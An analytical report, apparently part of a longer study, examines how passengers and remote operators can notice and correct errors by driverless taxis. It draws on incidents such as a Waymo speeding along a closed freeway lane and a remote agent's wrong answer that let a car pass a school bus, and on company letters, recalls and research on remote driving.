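Waymo describes the main controls on its help page *In-car features*. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California regulator that oversees passenger services, lists controls added more recently, including a way to move the drop-off point during the ride. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo on emergency calls and changes of destination.

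| What the passenger does | What happens next | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Taps "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | The car looks for a safe place to stop, unless the passenger cancels | Support staff may call to check, except near the end of the ride |
| Changes the destination, adds a stop or moves the drop-off point | The car changes course | Nobody needs to |
| Taps "Support" or calls from the app | A voice call opens | A support agent |
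| Marks the need for support as urgent on the screen | Support staff learn that the need is urgent | A support agent |
| Calls 911 through the app | Support staff also receive an urgent notification | An emergency dispatcher |
| Sounds the horn | People nearby hear it | Nobody |

None of these controls lets a passenger brake the car directly. "Pull over" comes closest, but the software picks the place, as InsideEVs' *The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car* points out. Stopping may take a few seconds on a street with free kerb space, but on a freeway the nearest suitable place may be beyond the next exit.

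A ride will also stop if anyone breaks the rules by sitting in the driver's seat or touching the steering wheel, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*. Waymo presumably intended this to keep people away from the controls, which a belted passenger in the back can't easily reach anyway.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, gives passengers an "emergency call" button above their seats and the same function on the screen and in the app. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, a company spokesperson said the button connects passengers to a representative, who contacts the emergency services if necessary. How soon the car stops therefore depends on what the representative can do.

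These controls work better for errors that unfold slowly than for sudden ones. A passenger whose taxi is heading for the wrong hospital entrance can move the drop-off point, but none of the controls works fast enough to stop a car that is about to run a red light.

### Elliot Slade's ride

One evening in May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo towards their home in San Francisco. They had been on Highway 101 for about five minutes when the car came to a construction zone, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

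Slade noticed early that the car was having trouble merging as lanes disappeared and other traffic merged, he said in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. He expected it to pull over, but it drove through the cones and accelerated along the closed lane, reaching 70 mph by his account. He could see construction signs, lights and what looked like trucks ahead. A highway patrol car came after them, and those in the car heard shouts of "Stop Waymo".

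He understood the danger but couldn't do anything about it. "No one was picking up," he told CBS News. He couldn't jump into the driver's seat, and he and his fiancée couldn't open the doors. By his estimate, the car sped along the lane for about 20 seconds. It then left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood. There, a Waymo representative came on the line, said that it had looked like a stressful experience and asked whether they wanted to continue the journey, but they took an Uber home.

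Accounts differ on whether Waymo's staff were involved earlier. CBS News's report suggests that the couple first heard from someone after the car had stopped. But in a comment on his own video, reproduced by the motoring site Guessing Headlights, Slade wrote that "a remote operator or something" came on just before the trouble began and told them to keep their seat belts on. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that a remote operator had taken over the car.

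These accounts are mostly compatible. Someone may have spoken to the couple as the car struggled to merge, nobody may have answered while it was speeding, and a representative may have called once it had parked. But Slade's comment doesn't establish that a remote operator was controlling the car. A voice asking passengers to keep their belts on could belong to a support agent with no influence over the driving, or even to a recording. Waymo could settle the matter from its logs, but in its public statement at the time it mentioned only a pause in freeway service and improvements to its software.

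Slade completed the first two steps of the time condition set out earlier, noticing and understanding the error, within seconds. He could not complete the third, acting, because he had nobody to talk to and no brake. A car travelling at 70 mph covers more than 600 metres in 20 seconds, so even if a support agent had answered promptly, the car would have travelled hundreds of metres through the roadworks while the agent worked out what was happening.

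The news reports don't mention whether Slade pressed "Pull over". Pressing it might not have helped much, because the same software that had just driven into a closed lane would have had to choose a safe place to stop. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software sometimes failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, and California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November after further cases, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

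The episode seems to have ended when the car took the exit on its own. Neither the passengers nor the police managed to stop it on the freeway, although the police had a siren and could see what was wrong.

### Getting out

Passengers can also get out when the car is stopped. Two people apparently did so in San Diego on 16 November 2026, when a Waymo had trouble at a trolley crossing beside the County Center-Little Italy station.

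The local transit agency has confirmed part of the story and is investigating why the car backed through the crossing gates, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Waymo did not respond to the broadcaster's questions. The evidence for what the passengers did is weaker. It comes from a station guard's account to the local television station CBS 8, as retold by Mondo, a Bosnian news site. He said that the car had stopped on the tracks with two passengers inside, and that they got out as soon as they saw the gates coming down. The empty car then reversed through a gate, breaking it and smashing the car's rear window. Nobody was hurt.

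If the guard is right, the passengers noticed the danger in time and protected themselves by getting out. They didn't correct the car's error. The car stayed on the tracks until it moved off by itself, and if it had stayed longer, somebody would still have had to warn the trolley driver.

In January 2026, a Waymo drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* reports that the passenger hurried out and the car continued down the tracks. A train was not far behind. The rail operator had northbound and southbound trains exchange passengers and turn back, and dealt with the disruption in under 15 minutes.

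Leaving the car can also be dangerous. In both cities the car moved soon after its passengers got out, and a car that starts moving could injure someone who still has one foot on the ground. On an ordinary road, the passenger may also step into traffic. In 2024, Waymo advised riders whose car had pulled over or stopped in the road to stay inside with their seat belts on and contact support. That advice is sensible at the edge of a busy street but bad on a railway crossing with the gates coming down, where a passenger has only seconds to realize that it doesn't apply.

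Clear instructions for that situation would be easy to provide. A car usually has a map that marks railway crossings, so a screen could tell passengers to leave if the car stopped on one. But the instruction won't appear if the software doesn't detect that the car is on the tracks, as may have happened in Phoenix after recent construction there. Passengers would therefore need to learn the rule beforehand, as airline passengers learn where the exits are.

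### Error or just odd driving?

Slade's car gave him unusually clear evidence that something was wrong. Passengers more often see behaviour that could be either an error or caution.

During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Michele Riva's Waymo kept driving through quieter streets, then stopped before a busy intersection with dead traffic lights, a minute from his destination, according to Fortune (2025). A careful human driver would also stop at such an intersection, but staying there may be an error. For a while, a passenger can't tell whether the car is waiting for a gap or is stuck.

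Sometimes a car behaves as designed and the result is still bad for the passenger. 404 Media interviewed a woman whose Waymo had stopped at a red light when a man stood in front of it. The car stayed still, as it should when a person is in the way, and displayed a message that help would come shortly. The men harassing her stood there for several more minutes. When they had gone, the car still didn't move, so she pressed the support button. The agent seemed to know about the problem already, and the car set off again. The passenger knew that the people in front of the car were a threat to her, which the software apparently hadn't detected.

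Outsiders may also expect too much of a passenger. In 2025, a Waymo carried a passenger through a police standoff in central Los Angeles, and many people who saw the video asked why the passenger hadn't stopped the car. Waymo said in ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* that the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. The passenger would have had to recognise the situation, find the stop control and press it within that time, and the car might then have stopped among the police.

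Experiments on supervising drivers are only a partial guide to how passengers would behave. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study failed to act even though they had pedals and instructions to intervene. Passengers have neither, so they probably wait even longer for the car to correct its error. But they also haven't been told for half an hour that they are responsible, and a nervous first-time rider may watch the road more closely than an owner who has made the same commute for a year.

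A direct test would show passengers a mixture of real errors and unusual but correct manoeuvres, and record how often and how soon they tried to intervene in each. The correct manoeuvres are needed because, if researchers counted only the errors that passengers caught, someone who tried to intervene at every corner would score highest.

False alarms matter because correct trips vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one trip in 10,000 includes a dangerous error that a passenger could see, that nine in ten passengers on those trips become alarmed, and that odd but correct driving alarms the passenger on one trip in 100 of the rest:

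- Dangerous trips each week: 500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50, of which 45 cause alarm.
- False alarms each week: about 1 percent of 499,950, or 5,000.
- Share of alarms that are justified: 45 ÷ 5,045, or about 0.9 percent.

So even fairly perceptive passengers would be wrong more than 99 times out of 100 when they raised an alarm. The company still couldn't ignore them, because 45 dangerous errors a week would be well worth catching. A passenger who reports cones flying over the bonnet is also far more likely to be right than one who reports a jolt.

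Better displays could reduce the false alarms. If Riva's screen had shown that the car was waiting because the traffic lights were out, he would have had less reason to think it was broken. But a display can also mislead passengers if, like the new one in Tesla's FSD, it repeats the software's mistakes. A worried passenger who sees no problem on the screen may trust the car for a few seconds longer. The display could therefore prevent some of the 45 justified alarms as well as some of the 5,000 unjustified ones, and designers should measure both effects before deciding that it is an improvement.

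### Should passengers have an emergency stop?

A button that braked the car at once would have let Slade stop it. A car braking hard from 70 mph on a dry road stops in roughly 70 metres and under five seconds, and his travelled almost nine times that far along the construction lane. It would have stopped in a closed lane, where ordinary traffic couldn't hit it from behind, although the pursuing patrol car might have.

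Pressing the same button a few seconds earlier would have been more dangerous. The car was then trying to merge on an open freeway, and stopping there would have left two people in a stationary car in front of fast traffic. A driver approaching at 70 mph who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs nearly 120 metres to stop. Many drivers would manage that, but a single driver looking at a phone could hit the car.

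The trade-off can be put in a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that the car really is making a dangerous error when the passenger presses the button, *H* the harm that stopping would then prevent, and *S* the harm that a sudden stop can be expected to cause in that place. Stopping is worthwhile when

**p × H > S**

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *S/H*. On a quiet street at 20 mph, a sudden stop rarely hurts anyone. If *S* is a thousandth of *H*, the button does more good than harm even when only 0.9 percent of presses are justified, as in the example above. On a freeway *S* might be a twentieth of *H*, and then at least 5 percent of presses would have to be justified. Unease about a strange manoeuvre wouldn't meet that standard, but the sight of the car ploughing through cones would.

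This is a reason to make the control behave differently in different places. At low speed it could brake. On a freeway it could slow the car, switch on the hazard lights, open a priority call and head for the shoulder. But the software would again have to determine where the car is, which was the problem in Slade's case. A passenger who keeps holding the button down could therefore be allowed to override the software and stop the car wherever it is. That would cause some bad stops, though probably far fewer than a button that stopped the car at the first touch.

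Misuse of an emergency stop button is a harder objection to answer. Children and drunk passengers may press it needlessly, and two passengers may disagree about whether to stop. A passenger under threat from outside often wants the car to keep going, as the woman whose car the men blocked surely did. An emergency stop would not have helped her, and it could have helped an attacker if one had got in with her.

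Waymo's staff can already cut a ride short when they think it necessary. In July 2026, the company disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). In September, it pulled over a car in San Francisco after detecting a firearm aboard (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'*). Police arrested a boy and a girl and found a loaded rifle. Staff were responding to the passengers' behaviour rather than the car's, and they had time to decide. Still, these stops weaken any claim that it is too risky for a person to end a driverless trip early. It is harder to get an alarmed passenger's request to someone who can act on it within seconds.

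### Passengers who are asleep, drunk, young or disabled

Passengers can do this only if somebody in the car is awake. Ditto Kasendar, a designer in Los Angeles, fell asleep on a six-minute ride home from a party. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers and eventually called 911. Firefighters woke him nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. A commander with the local emergency medical service, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, said that only about 3 percent of such calls lead to a hospital trip. Dispatchers can't know in advance which calls will, so they treat the case as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco officials haven't released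 a figure.

These numbers almost certainly understate how many passengers sleep, because they include only people who didn't respond to a voice in the car and leave out everyone who dozed through most of the trip and woke up on arrival. We can't calculate a rate either, because the companies don't publish statistics on sleeping customers. But we don't need a precise rate to show that an alert passenger can't be part of the safety case, since a company has to assume that on some trips nobody in the car will notice anything.

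Some of the passengers least able to supervise a driverless car are among those who benefit most from it. Taking a robotaxi after drinking is far better than driving home, and Waymo's regulatory filing includes a photograph of one of its cars at a Mothers Against Drunk Driving event, with a decal encouraging people to designate a driver. But late at night, when a closed road may be hardest to see, a passenger who has been drinking may be in no state to spot one or explain it to a support agent.

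Children may be alert but not know what a normal trip looks like. An adult who has driven for years can recognise that a car is on the wrong side of a row of cones, while a 15-year-old may only find it strange. The 15-year-old may also hesitate to call a company that has reported other teenagers to the police. Most people would want somebody to report the conduct in the two teenage cases above, but a young passenger who has had a drink and sees the car heading into floodwater should still feel able to press the button.

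Disabilities limit what some passengers can notice and do. A blind passenger can't see the cones or the map, though they may notice an unfamiliar turn or hear shouting. A deaf passenger can see these but can't use a voice call. Zoox's overhead button may be out of reach for someone who can't raise their arms, but the screen and the app offer the same call. A wheelchair user may be unable to get out quickly, which was the one thing that worked in San Diego, so a company can't rely on every passenger to escape from a car on the tracks.

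The company monitors passengers more systematically than they monitor the car. Support staff can look through interior cameras when they detect unusual activity. In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back seat. The car detected something unusual, and a remote assistant called her and then 911. This monitoring helps in a medical emergency but not with a wrong turn, because the cameras can show that a passenger looks worried without showing what they are worried about.

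Passengers in a Waymo can't use the steering wheel, since touching it ends the ride, so removing it would take little away from them. Zoox's car has no steering wheel, and its passengers sit facing each other, so some ride backwards and see a hazard later, if at all. The lack of a wheel matters more to workers who come to move a stranded car. After the San Diego incident, according to Mondo, a Waymo worker got in and drove the damaged car away. A worker sent to a car without a steering wheel would need another way to get it off the road.

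## How do remote operators help a driverless car?

When a driverless car stops at confusing roadworks, its software can send a question to someone at a desk, perhaps in another country, and the car can drive on once it has an answer. Usually no worker has to go out to the car. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from an inquiry that Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, opened in February 2026 by writing to seven companies. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Markey published it together with letters from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

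The companies' accounts of how their systems work are probably accurate, because misdescribing their controls to a senator would be a serious risk. The accounts are less useful for judging performance, because none of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles need help.

### From question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software detects the cones but can't determine which lane they are meant to close, so it sends that question to a remote agent. Meanwhile, it keeps control of the car and continues to use its sensor data. According to Waymo's letter, the software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, so a request doesn't always mean the car is stuck.

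The system matches the request with a free agent who has passed a certification test for that type of question. Requests range from simple checks, such as whether the cabin is clean, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents aren't assigned to particular cars, so the one who answers may know nothing about the trip so far. To catch up, the agent can watch live video from the exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. Rewinding helps if, for example, a worker who was waving traffic through has just turned away.

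The agent can then answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors show and may follow it, delay it or reject it. Waymo's letter describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

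The software usually resolves the situation before the agent replies. Either way, the agent is typically free to help another car after a few seconds. If remote help can't get a stopped car moving, Waymo sends roadside staff to collect it.

The software can reject an operator's advice, but this protects against some mistakes better than others. It can reject a proposed path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But if it requested help because it could not determine whether a lane was closed, it has little basis for checking the answer. This happened in Austin, where a Waymo passed a school bus after an agent answered its question incorrectly.

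At Motional, the car does more before a person gets involved. It usually stops or slows to a crawl, then sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026, a drop the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. This is good evidence that engineers can remove a particular reason for requesting help, but a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that the total number of requests fell.

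### How much control the operator has

The seven companies differ most in what they let a remote operator do when advice isn't enough. The table is based on their letters and on later correspondence summarised in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delays shown are one-way, between the vehicle and the operator.

| Company | The most an operator can do | Where operators work | Latency |
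|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path; sometimes direct the car to move or stop | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited input, which the software can override | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
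| Waymo | Prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Aurora and May Mobility give their remote operators no access to the steering, brakes or accelerator. Interiano presents this partly as a security measure, since there are no remote driving controls for an intruder to take over. But if the software can't find a safe way to follow an operator's advice, somebody may have to go to the vehicle.

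Tesla's operators have the widest powers. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla's letter is inconsistent about when they can take over. In one passage, the car's speed must be 2 mph or less, and in another, the car must be stationary. Either way, an operator can't take control of a Tesla that is speeding along a closed lane. The company says the purpose is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee. For example, an operator could move a car stranded on a railway crossing, if the connection worked and the operator learned of the problem in time.

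Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026 Waymo said that nobody had ever used the tool outside training, and Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported the company's claim that remote staff had never moved its robotaxis on US roads. Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide in November, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, so it currently has little need for the tool.

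Less is known about the Chinese services. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and its competitor WeRide use remote driving. Markey didn't write to either company, so his inquiry produced no comparable figures for their speed limits, staffing or delays.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) argues that the companies make too much of the difference between advising and driving. He says that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe enough together. Under SAE International's definitions, Waymo's agents aren't remote drivers, because they don't steer or brake in real time. But Koopman is right that they can still decide what the car does. For example, an agent who tells the car that a school bus isn't loading children has in effect decided that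 the car needn't stop.

Some of an operator's powers don't fit either category. Shi and colleagues describe a proposal for a separate one, *remote intervention*, in which an operator overrides the software without taking over the driving. Examples include ordering a safe stop, releasing a car to continue its trip and sounding the horn. An operator who can order a stop could correct an error that can be fixed without steering, such as a car heading towards a closed road, but somebody would still have to tell the operator about it.

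### Who is on duty, and what they don't see

In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once and some of the 70 belong to the team that handles crashes and other emergencies. By September the fleet had grown to over 3,800, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, but the article still used the earlier staffing figure, so the current ratio is uncertain.

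One person can serve dozens of cars because each needs attention only occasionally. A rough formula is:

**cars per operator = share of time the operator can be busy × 60 ÷ (requests per car per hour × minutes per request)**

Suppose each car sends two requests an hour and each takes half a minute to answer. These figures are invented, because Waymo hasn't published the real ones. Each car then needs one minute of attention an hour, so an operator who is busy half the time can serve 30 cars. If better software halves the number of requests, the same operator can serve 60. A remote driver has to stay with one car while driving it, which makes remote driving much more expensive than giving advice. This calculation holds only if requests arrive fairly evenly, which they won't in an emergency affecting a whole city.

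The arrangement works only because nobody watches the cars between requests. Waymo states in its letter that its agents "are not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles". Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests, and its software selects the car they connect to. Zoox writes that its remote team monitors the fleet, but that individual operators aren't "in the loop" until a car sends a request.

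A silent failure therefore produces no request, however many agents are on duty. An agent might notice the error while answering another question, such as whether a passenger has left the car, but no company could rely on that. Otherwise a passenger, police officer or bystander has to report it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) highlights this limit after the shooting in Austin where a stopped Waymo obstructed an ambulance crew. A system built to answer requests from cars is less suited to helping a member of the public who urgently needs a car to move.

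With 43 cars per agent, remote agents could not watch every car all the time, and constant monitoring might work poorly even with one car per agent. A remote monitor would probably be prone to the same vigilance decrement as a supervising driver, and would have a narrower view and no risk of being hurt in a crash.

Remote operators' working hours vary by company. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's shifts last seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's last about nine hours, and an agent who feels tired can log out while the system sends the next request to someone else. Answering a stream of short questions probably suits human attention better than watching an uneventful road, but on a quiet night an operator may wait a long time and then have to make sense of a strange scene in seconds. The letters describe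 these rules but don't include measurements of how accuracy changes over a shift, which we would need to judge them.

Markey's office particularly criticises Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines. These agents must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in local US road rules. The other six companies require a US licence, except that Motional employs a few people who can't get one because of a disability. Markey's office calls the lack of US licences at Waymo an unprecedented safety risk.

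A US licence is some evidence that a person knows American road rules, but those rules differ between states, and the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. To find out which centre is more reliable, someone would have to compare the error rates of agents in Michigan and the Philippines on the same types of question, because one mistake isn't enough evidence. Waymo could make this comparison, since it logs every interaction and measures whether its agents' answers are correct, but it treats detailed incident records as confidential.

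### What a few seconds rule out

The same report criticises the delay to the Philippines, which is two-thirds longer than the delay to the US centres. Waymo replies that the delay depends more on the route through the network than on distance, since its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay.

For answering questions, neither figure matters much. According to Waymo's letter, the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions and the time the agent takes to look and respond. Waymo doesn't give a number, so assume five seconds. A car travelling at 30 mph moves 13.4 metres every second:

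- During a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, it travels 13.4 × 0.25 = 3.4 metres.
- During the five seconds until the advice arrives, it travels 13.4 × 5 = 67 metres.

Moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would save a tenth of a second each way, or about 2.7 of those 67 metres. Most of the delay comes from the agent working out what is happening, so a clearer question or a better camera view could easily save more time than moving the agent closer.

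The car's software normally still brakes for obstacles while it waits for an answer, and the car may already be slowing down or standing still. The 67-metre calculation shows what would happen if safety depended on the answer. Waymo writes that it doesn't design these requests to help avoid collisions as they unfold.

Remote assistance works best when the software detects its own uncertainty and the car can wait safely, for example when it encounters unusual cones or a double-parked van. Remote operators can also help correct an error the software hasn't detected if someone reports it and the harm is minutes away, but they can't prevent an imminent collision.

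A remote agent can tell a car to stay out of a closed road if the car's software sends a question at the entrance. If the software wrongly classifies the road as open, the passenger may have to call support, and during a one-minute call at 30 mph the car will travel 800 metres. By then the car may need help getting out, which is harder if there are trenches or workers ahead.

### Driving a car from a distance

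Latency matters much more when a person steers the car remotely. A remote driver who turns the wheel and sees no immediate effect may turn it further and make the car turn too much.

The camera and display add to the network delay, according to *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022). At 60 frames a second, a new picture is available only every 17 milliseconds. The car's own machinery can add a longer delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the car's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels ten metres. The researchers considered their system safe below 20 kilometres an hour (about 12 mph), which is close to Tesla's limit of 10 mph.

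Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous at higher speeds. It adds that no research or federal standard has set a similar limit for remote assistance. Motional's pictures take about 300 milliseconds to reach its agents. That delay would be worrying if the agents were steering, but it matters less when they are approving a plan for a stopped car.

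The most detailed evidence on remote drivers' mistakes comes from Vay, a Berlin company whose staff drive cars remotely in Las Vegas. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 trainees who drove 14,292 kilometres on public roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather. Each trainee sat at a steering wheel with pedals in front of three screens and heard the traffic through headphones. A safety driver in the car could take over at any moment. Hans works for Vay, which had an interest in the results but also had data that outsiders could hardly have collected.

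The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a trainee's error, or about once every 78 kilometres. This count excludes interventions caused by technical failures or the mistakes of other road users.

| Reason for stepping in | Share of the 183 interventions |
|---|---|
| Didn't respond in time to another road user or an obstacle | 37.7% |
| Was about to leave the lane | 22.4% |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 19.1% |
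| Handled a light changing to red badly | 7.7% |
| Other | 13.1% |

Most of the late braking involved trainees with less than 200 kilometres of remote driving. In 25 of their 27 cases, the trainee had noticed the sign or traffic light and called it out, but braked too late or too gently. Unlike the Volvo drivers on the Swedish test track, the trainees knew that braking was their job.

This is only indirect evidence about the trainees' awareness, because Hans and Adamy measured neither awareness nor mental workload. The trainees also had to announce their intentions and any changes around the car to the safety driver. Speaking aloud may have kept them more attentive than they would have been working alone.

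A low speed limit would not have prevented most of these mistakes. The car was moving at less than 6 mph in about 61 percent of the cases involving other road users or obstacles, and in 44 percent of the lane departures. Many happened at junctions, where a remote driver has to judge gaps and angles from a screen. At 6 mph a car moves less than a metre in 300 milliseconds, so latency alone is unlikely to explain the mistakes. Tesla's limit is still a good idea because driving slowly makes such errors less harmful, but it doesn't make distances easier to judge on a flat screen.

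Practice appears to help a great deal. Trainees with less than 200 kilometres of experience reacted to a sign but failed to stop in time about once every 165 kilometres, compared with about once every 1,270 kilometres for those with 200 to 800 kilometres of experience. Overall, interventions fell sharply over the first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Some of this improvement may be due to a change in the group, as all 25 trainees contributed to the lowest experience band but only 16 to the highest. If the weaker trainees left or progressed more slowly, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. Following the same 16 people throughout would give a better estimate of the effect of practice.

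A companion paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), rates how serious the errors were. The researchers saw a significant chance of damage to the car in only two of the 183 interventions. Far more often, they judged that other road users would have had to adjust, but without an emergency manoeuvre, or that the car would have committed a minor violation. They acknowledge that they can't know what would have happened if the safety driver had waited.

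They also asked 19 remote drivers what they found difficult. Eleven named braking, mainly because they couldn't feel the car slow down and found it hard to judge distance and speed. Records from 20 drivers fit this account. Over 2,644 kilometres they braked harshly 558 times, or about once every five kilometres, often because they had started braking late for a stop sign or a red light. Braking counted as harsh if the car decelerated by more than 2.5 metres per second squared, which is well short of an emergency stop. Some drivers compensated, for example by releasing the accelerator earlier than felt necessary or lining up a marker on the screen with the stop line.

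These results don't apply directly to a stranded robotaxi. Vay's drivers steer for the whole trip, which Shi and colleagues call *continuous* remote driving. In *event-based* remote driving, the kind Tesla keeps for emergencies, the operator takes over mid-trip, in a situation the software couldn't handle. This operator has less time to get used to the road, but drives a shorter distance and usually starts from a standstill.

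Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that many services were wrong to choose remote assistance over remote driving. Remote assistance is easier to add to an existing car, they write, but the car must stop before an operator can help, which disrupts traffic. A remote driver can take over while the car is moving and steer it through miles of roadworks without lane markings. Their paper compares the two concepts without testing them, and Hans's employer sells remote driving. They overstate the need to stop, since Waymo's software can send a question and keep driving while it waits. Their argument is stronger for long stretches of road that the software can't handle, where advice on one obstacle won't help much with the next.

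A lost connection would do the most harm when a remote operator is guiding a car outside its operating domain. Brettin and colleagues consider the example of roadworks. If the connection fails there, the operator can no longer control the car, and the software may be unable to stop it safely because it wasn't designed to drive there. In earlier simulations of a city street, some of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line could be unsafe when another vehicle was following. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the car can bring itself to an acceptable stop without a connection. A company that followed this rule would have to make the car able to handle the roadworks alone, at least for the few seconds it needs to get out of the way.

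## When does remote help fail?

Remote help fails when an agent gives the car a wrong answer, when agents receive more requests than they can handle, or when the car or its connection stops working. All three have happened on public roads. Hiring more agents would shorten the wait for help but would do little for a car that can no longer drive.

### The wrong answer in Austin

According to the NTSB, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. Four other cars then drove past the bus before a remote agent in Michigan answered "No" to the Waymo's question about the bus's signals. The Waymo then passed the bus, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

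The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because Waymo's usual delay is a fraction of a second and several cars passed the bus after the Waymo stopped and before the agent replied. The agent may instead have misread the video. Flashing lights can look dark for a moment, and someone who sees traffic streaming past a bus may assume its signals are off. These are guesses, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

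Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars over a different fault that could lead them to pass school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces that fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. The software also had an older feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the road.

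The first known case happened on 22 September, and Waymo later linked 12 citations to the fault. Its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. The recall report doesn't mention remote agents. In the January case, the car stopped and waited, and then a person told it, in effect, that it could go. An update to the car's reasoning about blocked buses could not have corrected the person's answer.

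Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused and said it was confident that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers.

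Koopman disagrees. His rough calculation suggests that Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit over 10,000 such violations a year, but there are far more human drivers than Waymos. Settling the question would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group encountered, and Waymo says only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country.

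In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether Waymo's software update had fixed their school bus violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether "most" means a dozen cases or a hundred.

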